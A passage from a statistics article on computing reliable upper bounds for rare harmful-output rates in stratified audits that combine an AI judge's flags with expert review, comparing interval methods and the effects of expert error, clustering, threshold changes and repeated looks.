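The second half of Liu and Kott's study is the closest published match to this problem because it measures one-sided coverage in stratified samples. They divided a population of 6,000 into three equal strata and drew samples of 10 or 30 from each. They drew 1,000 stratified samples for each overall rate, so a measured coverage near 88% has a random error of about one percentage point. Most of their plots show lower bounds on proportions near 1, which, like their single-sample results, can be read as upper bounds on the rate of a rare harm.

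In the worst setting tested, the stratum with the least harm got 30 reviews and the other two got 10 each. When the overall harm rate was 5.9%, the strata had harm rates of about 11.5%, 5.9% and 0.3%, and the Clopper-Pearson bound with an effective sample size covered the true rate in 87.8% of samples. At nearby overall rates, coverage fell to 83.1% for the basic Kott-Liu bound and 74.1% for Cai's.

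When the most harmful stratum received the 30 reviews instead, the Clopper-Pearson version's coverage was above 95% at every rate. The basic Kott-Liu bound's coverage still dipped, but only to 88.8%.

Unequal sampling can lower coverage even when the strata have the same harm rate. With samples of 10, 30 and 10, the basic Kott-Liu bound's coverage fell to 82.0%. Coverage barely fell for the version that assumes equal rates, because that assumption was correct there. It fell to 84.4% in the worst setting, where the assumption was wrong.

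Liu and Kott simulated upper bounds for a rare trait that was six times as common in the riskiest stratum as in the safest. An AI judge tries to create a similar concentration. The bounds performed well when they over-sampled the riskiest stratum. When they under-sampled it, every method's coverage dipped when the true rate was near zero. For a given total sample size, sampling all strata at the same rate gave coverage closest to 95%.

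Over-sampling flagged outputs, the riskiest stratum, does not guarantee that the bound will reliably cover the true rate. In the worked example, the stratum with the higher harm rate also has the higher sampling rate, yet the bound covers the true rate only 32% of the time.

The difference is in which stratum holds most of the harm. In the referee's scenario, the strata were equal in size, so the riskiest one held two thirds of all cases and the safest one a ninth. In the worked example, the unflagged stratum has a tiny harm rate but 99% of the outputs, so it has 77% of the harm. The weights per review also differed by a factor of only three in Liu and Kott's design, against 33 in the worked example. An auditor who wants to know whether Liu and Kott's favourable result applies should look at the share of harm in the lightly sampled stratum, but an unflagged sample with no harmful outputs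 leaves that share uncertain.

### Where the missing coverage comes from

Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, simulated 648 survey designs to look for the cause of poor coverage. Each design had a population of about 10,000 in four strata, with people sometimes grouped into clusters of up to seven. The researchers drew 10,000 samples from each design and computed every interval twice, once with the effective sample size estimated from the data and once with its true value.

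The Wald interval had poor coverage with both the true and the estimated effective sample size. Coverage for the other intervals rarely fell seriously short with the true size, but all of them fell short with the estimated one, especially when samples contained few cases. Franco and colleagues conclude that estimating the variance causes most of the shortfall and that the choice among the better formulas matters less.

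The worked example fits this explanation. Its true effective sample size is about 1,960, slightly less than the 2,000 outputs that experts read. But in a typical audit, with three flagged harms and no unflagged ones, the estimate is about 50,200. If the auditor could use the true value, even an audit that found no harms would give a bound of about 0.153%, six times the true rate.

Franco and colleagues' remedy doesn't help an audit that samples outputs independently, though. It stabilizes the variance estimate by assuming that members of a cluster resemble one another to the same degree in every stratum. Without clusters, their estimator is algebraically the same as the ordinary one, so it still gives a variance of zero for an unflagged stratum with no confirmed harm.

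Their rates were also far from rare. The lowest was 5%, so even the smallest unclustered sample, of 30 people, contained 1.5 cases on average. They excluded every sample with an estimated variance of zero, which removes about a fifth of the 30-person samples at the 5% rate. In an audit of rare harms, the same rule would discard Outcome A. They recommend Wilson or uniform-prior intervals for two-sided use, which gives little guidance on upper bounds after a clean audit.

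The R survey function *svyciprop* offers several interval methods, including Korn and Graubard's. According to its R Documentation page, all of them cover the true proportion too rarely when it is close enough to zero or one, and none works when the observed proportion is exactly zero.

### Rare cases and very unequal weights

In *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays*, Bayer, Fay and Graubard (2022) tested confidence intervals at low rates with very unequal weights. They simulated surveys of a disease that affects 0.5% or 5% of people. Some surveys had 50 strata with 200 people sampled from each, and others had 8,000 people, each with an individual weight. They varied the weights from nearly equal to extremely unequal and ran 10,000 simulations for every combination of settings.

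The Korn-Graubard interval and another standard method, Agresti-Coull, lost coverage as the weights became more unequal. Their nominal 95% intervals covered the true rate less than 60% of the time when prevalence was 0.5%, the cases were concentrated in the most heavily weighted strata, and the standard deviation of the weights was more than four times their mean. The gamma interval of Fay and Feuer kept its coverage in every setting.

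That ratio of standard deviation to mean is a poor warning sign of low coverage in an audit. For the weights of the 2,000 reviews in the running example, the ratio is only 0.55, far below the level at which Bayer and colleagues saw the worst failures. Yet the Korn-Graubard bound can cover the true rate less often in this audit than in any of their surveys where coverage was slightly "below 60%".

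Their simulation design explains the difference. In each simulated survey, some strata contained cases and the rest contained none. In an audit, the flagged stratum can have a small weight and a moderate harm rate, while the unflagged stratum has a large weight and a very low but positive rate. The variance estimate then comes from the flagged harms and looks plausible, even though unflagged harms make up most of the true rate.

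The gamma method's protection came with wider intervals, often two or three times as wide as the others when the weights varied a lot. For a 2020 survey of coronavirus antibodies, Bayer and colleagues estimated intervals for 1,281 Hispanic adults, allowing for errors in the test. The upper limit was 11.75% with a Korn-Graubard component and 20.02% with a gamma component. They thought the shorter interval might be reasonable for that survey, given how it performed in simulations with similar weights.

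The gamma bound is much less conservative with two strata. In the running example, it is within about 2% of the exact bound in all three outcomes. In Outcome B, it is 13 times as high as the Korn-Graubard bound because the Korn-Graubard bound is too low.

### Minimum coverage over all pairs of rates

Most simulations report coverage only at selected rates, but Lu, Wang and Xie searched for the minimum. Their paper, *Exact interval estimation for the linear combination of binomial proportions*, compares six approximate 95% intervals for a weighted sum of two proportions in four settings. They computed the coverage directly at each pair of rates instead of simulating it.

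None of the six reached 95% in any setting. Their minimum coverage ranged from 78% to 92%:

| Interval | Minimum coverage across the four settings |
|---|---|
| Jeffreys-Perks | 78% to 86% |
| Likelihood ratio | 83% |
| Score | 84% to 86% |
| Adjusted score | 85% to 87% |
| Fiducial | 89% to 91% |
| Added counts (Price and Bonett) | 90% to 92% |

The adjusted score and Jeffreys-Perks intervals are two of the weaker choices by minimum coverage, although statisticians working on quarantine inspection had earlier recommended the first for small samples and the second where ease of calculation matters. With three strata, coverage of the interval that combines Wilson limits by the MOVER method fell to 75% in one setting and 60% in another, although Lu, Wang and Xie note that its short length makes it look like the best of the group.

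These numbers give the coverage of two-sided intervals, not upper bounds. A two-sided interval can also miss the true rate because its lower limit is too high, and for rare harms these misses often cause the lowest coverage. For example, if experts find one harm in $n$ reviews from a single sample, the lower limit of the 95% Wilson interval is about $0.18/n$. At a true rate just below that, experts find at least one harm in 16% of audits, and the whole interval is then above the true rate. Coverage is therefore 84%, even though the upper limit is above the true rate in every audit.

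That kind of failure doesn't matter for a claim that the harm rate is below some limit. In the running example, the upper score bound has 93% coverage when the true rate is just above its zero-harm bound, which is much closer to the target than the two-sided version's minimum of 84%. The low two-sided figures are a reason to calculate one-sided coverage for the planned sample sizes, but they are not enough to rule out the score or MOVER bounds.

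*Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) estimates how often self-driving cars behave in particular ways. Its design resembles an audit in that people review different tiers of recorded events at different rates. It reports errors at the lower and upper limits separately, as an auditor would want. With common events, all three methods tested (Wald, gamma and a parametric bootstrap) had more distorted coverage when reviewers examined only a small share of events, and the bootstrap improved fastest as that share rose. The bootstrap loses this advantage when a sample contains no events.

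*Confidence intervals for weighted proportions* compares methods for a stratified survey of depression in adolescents, including some that substitute exact limits when a stratum contains no cases. Coverage tended to be too low for methods based on the binomial variance and too high for methods based on the F-distribution, which gives another way to write Clopper-Pearson limits. Combining F-based limits for the separate strata and rescaling them gave the best coverage. The stratified Wilson and MOVER methods similarly reduce the sum of separate limits.

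### How much coverage a lower bound costs

The final table compares the value of each bound with its coverage in the running example. Each coverage figure is for a true rate just above the bound to its left, with the harm split between the strata in the way that gives the lowest coverage at that rate.

| Method | Bound in Outcome A | Coverage | Bound in Outcome B | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
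| Melding | 0.200% | 95% | 0.206% | 96% |
| Exact, ordered by estimated rate | 0.198% | 95% | 0.199% | 95% |
| Gamma (Fay and Feuer) | 0.198% | 95% | 0.203% | 95% |
| MOVER, Clopper-Pearson limits | 0.198% | 95% | 0.204% | 95% |
| Stratified Wilson | 0.184% | 94% | 0.193% | 95% |
| Score | 0.178% | 93% | 0.184% | 94% |
| Gamma, mid-P version | 0.152% | 90% | 0.159% | 91% |
| Pooled Clopper-Pearson | 0.150% | 90% | 0.387% | 84% |
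| Jeffreys prior for each stratum | 0.128% | 86% | 0.134% | 87% |
| Pooled Jeffreys | 0.096% | 77% | 0.351% | 78% |
| Korn-Graubard | 0.150% | 54% | 0.015% | 39% |
| Wald | 0 | 0% | 0.012% | 15% |

The lower the bound a formula gives after a clean audit, the lower the coverage it can guarantee. If the judge misses every harm and the true rate is just above a published bound $B$, the share of clean audits is about $e^{-B/0.00066}$, where 0.00066 is the weight of one unflagged review. Coverage therefore can't exceed $1-e^{-B/0.00066}$. A developer who wants to publish 0.1% after Outcome A has to accept coverage of 78% or less if the judge misses every harm, or justify an assumption that rules out that case. Guaranteeing 99% coverage would require a bound of about 0.30%.

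The Korn-Graubard bound does worse than this limit in Outcome A because it fails after other audits as well as clean ones. At a true rate just above 0.150%, it also fails after many audits that find dozens of flagged harms but no unflagged ones. Coverage is lowest, at 54%, with a fairly good judge that catches about 70% of the harm.

In Outcome B, a higher bound doesn't always mean better coverage. The two pooled bounds are by far the highest, mostly because of flagged harms. But if all the harm is in unflagged outputs, a true rate just above 0.387% still produces three or fewer harms in 16% of audits. If flagged outputs are at least as harmful as unflagged ones, the pooled Clopper-Pearson bound regains its 95% coverage in both outcomes, while pooled Jeffreys coverage rises only to 85% in Outcome A and 92% in Outcome B.

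## Conditions the bounds need, and the cost when they fail

The bounds so far assume that experts recognise every harm, that the reviewed outputs are independent random draws, and that the auditor knows the weights. They also assume that nobody chose the strata or the stopping point after seeing the results. The table shows how some common departures from these assumptions change the 0.198% bound after a clean audit (Outcome A).

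| Departure | Bound after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| None | 0.198% |
| Experts recognise only 80% of harms | 0.25% |
| Experts read whole conversations of five outputs, and harms fill whole conversations | 0.98% |
| The judge failed to run on 0.1% of outputs, and nobody reviewed them | 0.30% |
| The auditor may go on reviewing after finding a harm and stop at any time | 0.22% |
| Ten separate audits, with all ten bounds meant to hold together | 0.35% |

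### Experts who miss harms or confirm false ones

A clean audit limits the rate of harm that experts can recognise to 0.198%. If they recognise only 80% of the harmful outputs they read, the rate of all harm can be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as high, so the bound rises to about 0.25%. The 80% must hold for unflagged harms, because the worst case puts all the harm in unflagged outputs. The judge has already missed these harms, and experts may find them harder to recognise too. If experts recognise only half of them, the bound is 0.40%.

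Webber, Oard and colleagues (2010), in *Assessor error in stratified evaluation*, proposed that an authority check a sample of the assessors' judgements and estimate error rates from it. When an audit finds no harms, this check provides little information about missed ones. At a true harm rate of 0.25%, experts with 80% sensitivity would miss fewer than one harm on average in 1,500 unflagged reviews, and an authority who rechecked a tenth of those reviews would probably find nothing. The auditor learns more by mixing known harms into the review queue without telling the experts which they are. Experts should not see the judge's labels either, since they may read an output less carefully if they know it was unflagged.

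*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) observes that AI developers rarely treat human ratings as measurements with systematic errors. The paper uses rater models from educational testing to separate the quality of an output from the severity of the person who rated it. Such a model needs ratings that vary, but in a clean audit every verdict is "harmless", so the auditor would have to fit the model to the planted harms.

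False confirmations push the bound up. Suppose experts wrongly confirm one harmless output in 1,000. Even if the system never produced a harm, they would report at least one unflagged harm in 78% of audits, and the bound would then be 0.31% or more. An auditor who ignores false confirmations publishes a bound that is safe but higher than necessary. A second expert can check each confirmed harm with little extra work because there are so few, but may also reject real ones. If the first expert recognises 80% of harms and the second upholds 90% of those, the combined sensitivity is 72% and the bound after a clean audit is 0.27%.

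Bayer and colleagues carry both kinds of error into one melded interval. Let $a$ be the share of harmful outputs that experts confirm and $f$ the share of harmless outputs that they wrongly confirm. The rate of confirmed harm is then $\theta'=a\theta+f(1-\theta)$, and solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta=\frac{\theta'-f}{a-f}.$$

The auditor tests the experts on outputs whose status is known. The auditor then draws $\theta'$ from its upper confidence distribution and $a$ and $f$ from their lower ones, and reports the 95th percentile of the resulting values of $\theta$. The lower distributions are the cautious choice because a smaller $a$ or $f$ makes $\theta$ larger.

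Suppose the experts recognise 48 of 60 known harms and wrongly confirm none of 300 harmless outputs. The lower distribution for $f$ is then fixed at zero, and the bound in Outcome A is 0.253%, slightly above the 0.247% from treating the 80% recognition rate as exact. If they had recognised 8 of 10 known harms instead, the bound would be 0.288%.

In simulations by Bayer and colleagues, intervals that ignored false positives contained the true rate about 0% of the time whenever specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) was below 100%. With a specificity of 90% and a disease that affects 0.5% of people, about 10% of tests are positive, so the whole two-sided interval lies above the true rate, though an upper bound would still hold. The corrected intervals kept their coverage but were sometimes 12 percentage points wide, even when the disease was rare.

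### Outputs from the same conversation

Outputs from the same conversation may not be independent. Auditors may still record a verdict on each one, because experts often have to read the whole conversation to judge a single output. Suppose the 1,500 unflagged outputs come from 300 conversations with five outputs each, and a harmful conversation is harmful in all five. The audit then has only 300 independent chances to find harm, and the bound is $0.99\times(1-0.05^{1/300})$, or 0.98%, five times as high as before.

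If a harmful conversation contains $k$ harmful outputs on average, the bound is about $k$ times 0.198%, or 0.40% when $k=2$. $k$ can't be estimated from a clean audit, because the audit contains no harmful conversations.

Survey researchers deal with this problem by dividing the sample size by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of people or outputs in a cluster and $\rho$ measures how alike they are. *Prevalence of post-traumatic symptomatology and anxiety*, a survey of staff in Italian care homes, assumed a $\rho$ of 0.05 beforehand and calculated 0.08 afterwards. For conversations of five outputs, those values would give bounds of 0.237% and 0.261%. A user who has found a way around a chatbot's safeguards will probably keep using it, so harmful outputs may cluster far more strongly than anxiety among colleagues. If harm always filled whole conversations, $\rho$ would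 be 1.

The Wald and Wilson intervals suit simple random samples and are not designed for clusters, as *Geostatistical analysis and mapping of malaria risk in children of Mozambique* notes, but nothing in their output shows when a sample is clustered. *How Big of a Problem is Analytic Error in Secondary Analyses* measures the effect of ignoring the sample design in survey data by comparing the variance that accounts for the full design with the variance that ignores it. When an audit finds no harmful outputs, both estimated variances are zero, so this comparison cannot measure the effect.

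The best remedy is to draw outputs individually. If the running example had 198,000 conversations of five unflagged outputs each, 1,500 outputs drawn at random would nearly all come from different conversations. Experts can read the rest of a conversation for context, provided they judge only the sampled output. The binomial calculation then holds for the outputs already produced, however strongly the harms cluster. If experts must judge whole conversations, the auditor should publish a bound on the share of conversations that contain a harm. If they review 300 unflagged conversations and find no harms, that bound is about 1%.

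### Missing and estimated weights

The auditor knows the weights only if the judge labelled every output. A judge can time out, refuse, or receive an output too long to process. Outputs without a label form a third stratum, and if experts review none of them, all could be harmful. If they make up 0.1% of the total, the bound rises by nearly 0.1 percentage points, to 0.30%. Counting every unlabelled output as unflagged before drawing the sample avoids this increase.

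A company may also save money by running the judge on only part of its traffic. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 randomly chosen outputs and flags 100. The flagged share is then an estimate, and the bound needs an extra step:

1. Set aside part of the 5% error, say 0.5%, for the flagged share, and compute its two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. Here it runs from about 0.74% to 1.31%.
2. Compute the bound on the harm rate with the remaining 4.5% error, for every flagged share in that interval.
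3. Report the highest result.

This gives 0.205% in Outcome A if the experts again review 500 flagged and 1,500 unflagged outputs, though the judge would have to search more traffic to find that many flagged ones. A shortcut gives a slightly lower bound in this outcome. The unflagged share cannot exceed 100%, so the bound cannot exceed $1-0.05^{1/1500}$, or 0.200%, unless the judge flags more than a quarter of all outputs.

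Using estimated weights raises the bound more when the bound relies on the flagged reviews. If the auditor assumes that flagged outputs are at least 100 times as harmful as unflagged ones, the three steps raise the bound from 0.0116% to 0.0138%, about a fifth.

Shen and colleagues build this uncertainty into their likelihood. They use a small set of outputs labelled by both people and the judge, and a much larger set labelled only by the judge. The flagged share in the larger set provides evidence about the harm rate and the judge's error rates together. Both sets must come from the same target model, so a company can't estimate the flagged share on last year's system and apply it to this year's.

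### Thresholds changed after review

Many judges give each output a score, and the auditor chooses the threshold above which an output counts as flagged. Changing the threshold after seeing the experts' labels breaks the bound's guarantee. In Outcome C, experts confirmed three flagged harms and one unflagged harm, which gives a bound of 0.314%. Suppose the unflagged harm scored just below the threshold, and the auditor then lowers the threshold so that the judge flags 2% of outputs instead of 1%. About 15 of the 1,500 unflagged reviews, including the harmful one, move to the flagged stratum.

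The audit now appears to have found four harms in 515 flagged reviews and none in 1,485 unflagged ones. The same exact method gives 0.202%, and the estimate falls from 720 to 155 harmful outputs per million, although experts have reviewed no additional outputs. This estimate is wrong because it treats the 515 reviews as a random sample of the 20,000 flagged outputs. Experts read one in 20 of the original 10,000 but only one in 660 of the newly flagged ones. The harmful output that moved from the unflagged group to the flagged group therefore still represents 660 outputs, and weighting it correctly keeps the estimate at about 720 per million.

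An auditor who lowers the threshold until every confirmed harm is flagged will always have an unflagged sample with no confirmed harms. Suppose 3,000 outputs in a million are harmful, and all of them score between the original threshold and the lowered one. With the original threshold, experts would find four or five harmful outputs on average in the unflagged sample, and the exact bound would be above the true rate of 0.3% in at least 95% of audits. With the lowered threshold, the bound would be a little over 0.2%, which is too low, in practically every audit.

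Correct weights do not fully restore the guarantee if the labels influenced the choice of threshold. An exact bound requires the auditor to fix a ranking of all possible results in advance, but here the strata, and therefore the ranking, depend on the observed result. The auditor can use old labels to choose a better threshold for the next audit if experts then review fresh samples from the new strata. If the threshold changes halfway through a period, as it did between the two months of the Ash audit, each part needs its own flagged and unflagged strata.

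### Repeated looks at the results

Suppose a developer wants to claim a harm rate of at most 0.2%, and experts review unflagged outputs until the Clopper-Pearson bound for that stratum, multiplied by its weight, is low enough to support the claim. They can stop after about 1,480 reviews if they have found no harms, 2,350 if they have found one, 3,120 for two, 3,840 for three or 4,530 for four. If the judge misses every harm and the true rate is just above 0.2%, the bound has a 5% chance of being low enough at each stopping point considered alone, but about a 12% chance of being low enough at one or more of them. Coverage is therefore about 88% instead of 95%, and it falls further if the budget allows more reviews.

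In *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification*, Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues call this effect sequential testing bias. They describe a team that tests a series of text classifiers and stops at the first one that reaches its target. This may be unacceptable if the team has to certify the classifier to a court. A developer who audits successive versions of a chatbot and publishes the first good result introduces the same bias.

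The simplest protection is to fix the number of reviews in advance and publish the bound only at the end. Experts can still look at the results along the way. If they find something serious, the developer can stop early to repair the system, as long as it publishes no bound from the abandoned audit.

An auditor who wants several chances to stop can divide the 5% error among them. With five planned looks at the data and 1% error for each, the bound is 0.304% after an audit of the usual size that finds no harms. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) divides the error among an unlimited number of looks, with $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$ for the look after $n$ observations, where $\delta$ is the total error. It combines this schedule with Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for the low variance of rare harms. After 1,500 reviews without a harm, the resulting upper limit for the sampled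 stratum is 7.9%, far too high to be useful here.

#### Betting against a harm rate

Better sequential methods resemble a bet against a candidate harm rate $\mu$. In the version in *Test Martingales for bounded random variables* (2021), the auditor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each review by

$$1-c+c\,\frac{1-X}{1-\mu},$$

where $X$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, and $c$ is the share of the stake that the auditor wagers. Harmless outputs increase the stake and harmful ones reduce it. If the true rate is $\mu$ or higher, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore rule out every rate against which the stake has reached 20, whenever the audit stops.

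Wagering everything ($c=1$) multiplies the stake by $1/(1-\mu)$ after each harmless output. After $n$ harmless outputs, the stake has reached 20 exactly when $(1-\mu)^n\le0.05$, which is the condition for the ordinary zero-harm bound. Checking the bound repeatedly therefore doesn't loosen it while the audit has found no harm. But a single harm reduces the stake to zero, so the bound can never fall again.

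Wagering less allows the audit to continue after a harm, at the price of a higher bound. The table gives bounds for 500 flagged and 1,500 unflagged reviews when experts find no flagged harms:

| Unflagged harms | Fixed number of reviews | Any stopping time, 90% wagered | Any stopping time, 50% wagered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.198% | 0.220% | 0.395% |
| 1 | 0.313% | 0.389% | 0.487% |
| 2 | 0.416% | 0.557% | 0.578% |

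Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024) extend betting to strata in *Sequential stratified inference for the mean*. For each way of dividing a candidate overall rate between the strata, they run a separate bet in every stratum and multiply the stakes. They rule out the candidate only when the smallest product over all divisions reaches 20. This is a sequential form of the worst-case search for an exact bound. Their tests give lower bounds on a mean, so an auditor would apply them to the share of harmless outputs. The auditor can also use earlier results to choose which stratum to sample next.

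Reducing the number of reviews can require more computing time. In one set of simulated election audits with two strata, Spertus and colleagues divided the possible splits into bands and adapted the bets to each. With a single band, the tests needed the maximum of 400 ballots on average and took 0.3 seconds. With 100 bands, they needed 57 ballots and took about 20 seconds. Some simple rules for betting and sampling never reach a conclusion for certain populations, however many ballots the auditor reads. The method usually needed fewer ballots than adding separate sequential bounds for each stratum, but Spertus and colleagues did not compare it with a bound for a fixed sample size. Their examples also have vote shares near one half, so they are weak evidence about how much review and computing rare harms would require.

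*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a sequential method designed for audits with LLM judges. The judges' outputs influence each item's chance of human review, and weights correct for the unequal chances. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. That width is 50 times the bound in Outcome A, so the saving may not carry over to an audit of rare harms.

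A test of a sequential bound has to check it after every review, because a single failure can mislead an auditor who stops at that point. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) does this for estimates of labelling errors in datasets, with up to 5,000 reviews. One of the methods it compares held at every step in 90 of 100 simulated audits on one dataset and in 97 or 98 of 100 on three others.

### Several bounds at once

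A company might publish bounds for ten models, each with its own audit. In the worst case, every true rate is just above the zero-harm bound. Each bound is then too low in 5% of audits, and at least one of the ten is too low 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction lowers each audit's error probability from 5% to 0.5%. The 3.00 in the zero-harm formula becomes $\ln 200=5.30$, which raises every bound by about 77%, from 0.198% to 0.35%.

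The same correction applies to ten harm categories if each has its own judge and samples. It is unnecessary after a clean audit if experts check every reviewed output for all ten categories. The rate of any one category cannot exceed the overall harm rate, so the overall bound of 0.198% applies to all ten at once.

Separate bounds for each category are worthwhile when one category is much more common than the others. If experts confirm many cases of mildly offensive language and none of help with weapons, the auditor learns little about weapons from the overall bound. The auditor can assign most of the 5% error probability to the most serious category and less to the others, as long as they choose the split before the reviews. An auditor who publishes only the categories with good results still has to split the 5% across all the categories, including the unpublished ones.

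### Which outputs the bound describes

The bound applies to the outputs the auditor sampled from. It should therefore be published with the system version, the dates, the users and the experts' definition of harm. If the sample includes only users who agreed to share their data, the bound covers only outputs to those users.

The bound also applies only to the average rate over the whole period. If the million outputs in the running example were one month's traffic, the 0.198% bound would allow 1,975 harmful outputs in that month. They could all have occurred on one day, making nearly 6% of that day's outputs harmful. An auditor who suspects a bad day should sample that day separately.

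A change in the user base can make the bound wrong even if the model stays the same. Suppose 0.5% of the audited outputs went to a group of users who receive all the harm. A clean audit would be compatible with a harm rate of about 40% in that group. If the group later grew to 5% of traffic and its harm rate stayed the same, the overall rate would be about 2%, ten times the published bound of about 0.2%.

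If the auditor can identify such groups in advance, they can serve as strata whose weights change later. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) distinguishes the population that a claim describes from the population that researchers sampled. An auditor who wants to choose the weights after seeing the data needs bounds that hold for every stratum at once. In Hait's benchmark with $J$ equally weighted strata, this requirement makes an interval at least $\sqrt J$ times as wide, or at least 41% wider with two strata. The increase is smaller for the flagged and unflagged strata in Outcome A, where the sum of separate bounds is 0.250% instead of 0.198%. New weights correct only for a change in the mix of outputs, so the harm rates within the strata must stay the same.

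A new model can change those rates too, and reviews of the old model don't limit the new one's harm rate. Running the new model on old requests and reviewing its answers gives a valid bound for those requests, but people may use the new model differently. A new judge causes fewer problems because the auditor can use its flags to define strata for the next audit without changing what the old bound means. After a model change, supporting the same 0.198% limit requires reviewing another 1,500 unflagged outputs and finding no harm, plus reviewing enough flagged outputs to keep that stratum from raising the bound. A developer that updates its system every month would have to repeat the audit every month or stop making the claim.
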